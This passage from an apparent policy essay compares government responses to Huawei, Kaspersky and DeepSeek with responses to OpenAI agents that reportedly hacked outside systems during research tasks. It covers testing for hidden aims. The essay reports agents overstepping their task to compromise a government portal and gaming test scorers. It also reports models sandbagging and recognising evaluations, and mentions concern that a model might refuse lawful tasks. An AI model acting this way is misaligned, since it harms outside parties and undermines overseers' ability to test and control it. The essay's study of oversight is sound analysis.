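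The American reaction was similar. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost* (2026), a Reuters story, reported fears that strict safeguards on American models would drive customers to Chinese competitors. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company, people in both countries were already discussing which country's models would benefit.

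Later Chinese accounts were more sober. On 29 August Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, described the breach in neutral, technical language and stressed that no human had told the agents to attack. But in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to The Korea Times, Beijing also dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

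But Chinese regulators had been writing about AI escaping human control for almost two years before the breach. NDTV traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had summoned Nvidia, joined other agencies in issuing guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. These apply to Chinese developers, so Beijing's concern about loss of control is not just a way to criticise American companies. It is less clear how strictly anyone enforces the guidelines.

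Some in the Chinese industry think the danger has not reached them yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter this type of risk, and said its makers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems more worried. In a recent paper, he and his co-authors warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

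### The responses side by side

| Case | Whom officials feared the product served | Main public evidence | Measure | Binding? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in the US | The Chinese state | Chinese law, company ties and evasive answers | Federal purchasing ban, then removal from networks | Yes | Almost six years from the House report to the purchasing ban |
| Kaspersky in the US | The Russian state | Russian law, the software's access and disputed press reports | Removal from federal systems, then a ban on sales | Yes | About eight months from the first official concerns to the removal order, almost seven years more to the sales ban |
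| Nvidia in China | The American state | A bill in Congress and remarks by American experts | Summons, and notices discouraging purchases | Partly | About 11 weeks from the bill to the summons |
| DeepSeek in the US | The Chinese state | Data stored in China, flaws in the app | Removal from civilian agencies | Yes | About 18 months from R1's release to the order |
| OpenAI's agents in the US | No one | OpenAI's own reports and an outside investigation | Voluntary accord, inquiries, a state lawsuit | Not so far, though the lawsuit could lead to an order | 11 weeks from the breach to the accord |
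| OpenAI's agent in Australia | No one | OpenAI's admission, and a flaw that the agency confirmed | Hearing, taskforce, planned law | Not yet | Under four weeks from reading the email to the hearing |

OpenAI's agents have faced the weakest measures so far, even though the evidence against them is the strongest. This is partly a double standard. The D.C. Circuit had let Congress ban Kaspersky without waiting for provable harm, whereas OpenAI's agents had already caused harm. The Pentagon also kept treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because Claude might refuse a lawful task, and the same court upheld that position in September.

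The comparison is unfair in some ways, though. Excluding a product protects the organisation that would have used it, but these agents harmed outsiders. Deleting ChatGPT from every Australian government computer would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal. A ban on buying the prototype would also have had no effect, because OpenAI never sold it.

The times in the table also have different starting points. Five months is a short time to write a law, and Congress took far longer with Huawei. The harms differ too. A hostile state might shut down a phone network in a war, whereas OpenAI's agents took some data and credentials.

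OpenAI also admitted what had happened and gave outsiders access, so governments may have seen less need to compel it. But Kaspersky had made similar offers, and the Commerce Department held its proposals to a standard that was almost impossible to meet.

The US federal government has not required developers to contain their agents and report escapes, and Australia is still preparing a law that would.

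### Reasons for suspicion to carry over

Inspectors cannot determine an AI model's aims from its weights, just as they could not tell from Kaspersky's software what Moscow might order. The argument for banning Kaspersky rested on the expected harm, whoever was behind it, so it applies equally well to an AI agent.

Many of the defences are the same too. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, recommends treating every agent as a potential insider threat and restricting its privileges, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI now wants several overlapping, independent controls, similar to the designs that trust no component. Both approaches can be used without first deciding whether the agent is disloyal, badly trained or under a hacker's control.

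Governments could copy their reporting rules for foreign-linked technology almost word for word to cover escaped AI agents. American contractors have three business days to report any DeepSeek products they find, whereas OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about an intrusion it had already documented. A similar deadline for escaped agents would impose little burden, and OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

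An AI agent is easier to investigate than a foreign state in one respect, because a developer can run a model a thousand times to see how often it misbehaves. No such test could show how often the Russian government would misuse an antivirus program. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their task. The company found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce this behavior more than a hundredfold. The figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but outsiders with enough access could check it.

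### Reasons it has not

Much of the law on untrusted technology applies only when a foreign adversary is involved. This is why the Commerce Department could use its supply-chain rules against Kaspersky but cannot use them against OpenAI. The broader law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic might apply to an American developer whose model has unintended goals, but nobody has tested that in court.

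A threat is also easier to explain when a foreign government is involved. When senators asked intelligence chiefs whether they would install Kaspersky software, people understood why they said no. With OpenAI's agents, an official has to explain that a company built something it did not fully understand, tested it badly and then lost track of it, with no enemy involved.

Governments' reliance on AI companies also makes it harder to act against them. The Australian government wanted to attract investment from American AI companies while it was investigating one of them. The Pentagon had signed up four American AI developers in 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and excluding OpenAI as well as Anthropic would have left it with two. Reliance has also slowed decisions about foreign products. Britain at first kept Huawei partly because it had few other suppliers, so slow action against OpenAI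 does not by itself prove that officials are indifferent.

Officials have also learned to look for leaks, the main concern behind the DeepSeek order. In an email, OpenAI assured Services Australia that no patient records, personal information or credentials had leaked. That matters, but reviewers who looked only for stolen records might have called the incident minor, even though an agent given a research task had decided to hack a government website.

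### Testing for aims as well as leaks

Dangerous behaviour by agents may be too rare for ordinary testing to catch. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent breaks into an outside system once in a million runs, and a government institute tests it 10,000 times. The chance that the institute sees even one break-in is

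1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A developer that carries out a billion runs would expect about a thousand break-ins. Testers are more likely to catch bad behaviour if they choose situations that provoke it, such as impossible tasks, but they have to think of those situations first.

Researchers have had some success in finding a model's hidden objective when they know one exists. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is more encouraging for a developer than for a government that tests a closed model from outside. In December 2025 researchers including a team at the UK AI Security Institute reported on a harder exercise,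 in which some models deliberately hid their abilities and testers could not reliably tell which ones.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best model distinguished test conversations from real ones well above chance, though not quite as well as people did. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, reported that extra training had cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, which explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use.

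OpenAI's agents recognised that they were in a test and misbehaved to pass it, adapting to the checks they predicted the scorer would make. This differs from the usual worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. A model that recognises an official safety test might adapt to that as well.

METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it, which it says could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigators would need deep access to the developer's records and models. Britain got such access to Huawei's source code by making it part of the arrangement for using the company's equipment, whereas METR and Redwood got access because OpenAI invited them. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, while China's standards allow developers to commission outside assessments but include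 no proposal for permanent monitors, according to NDTV.
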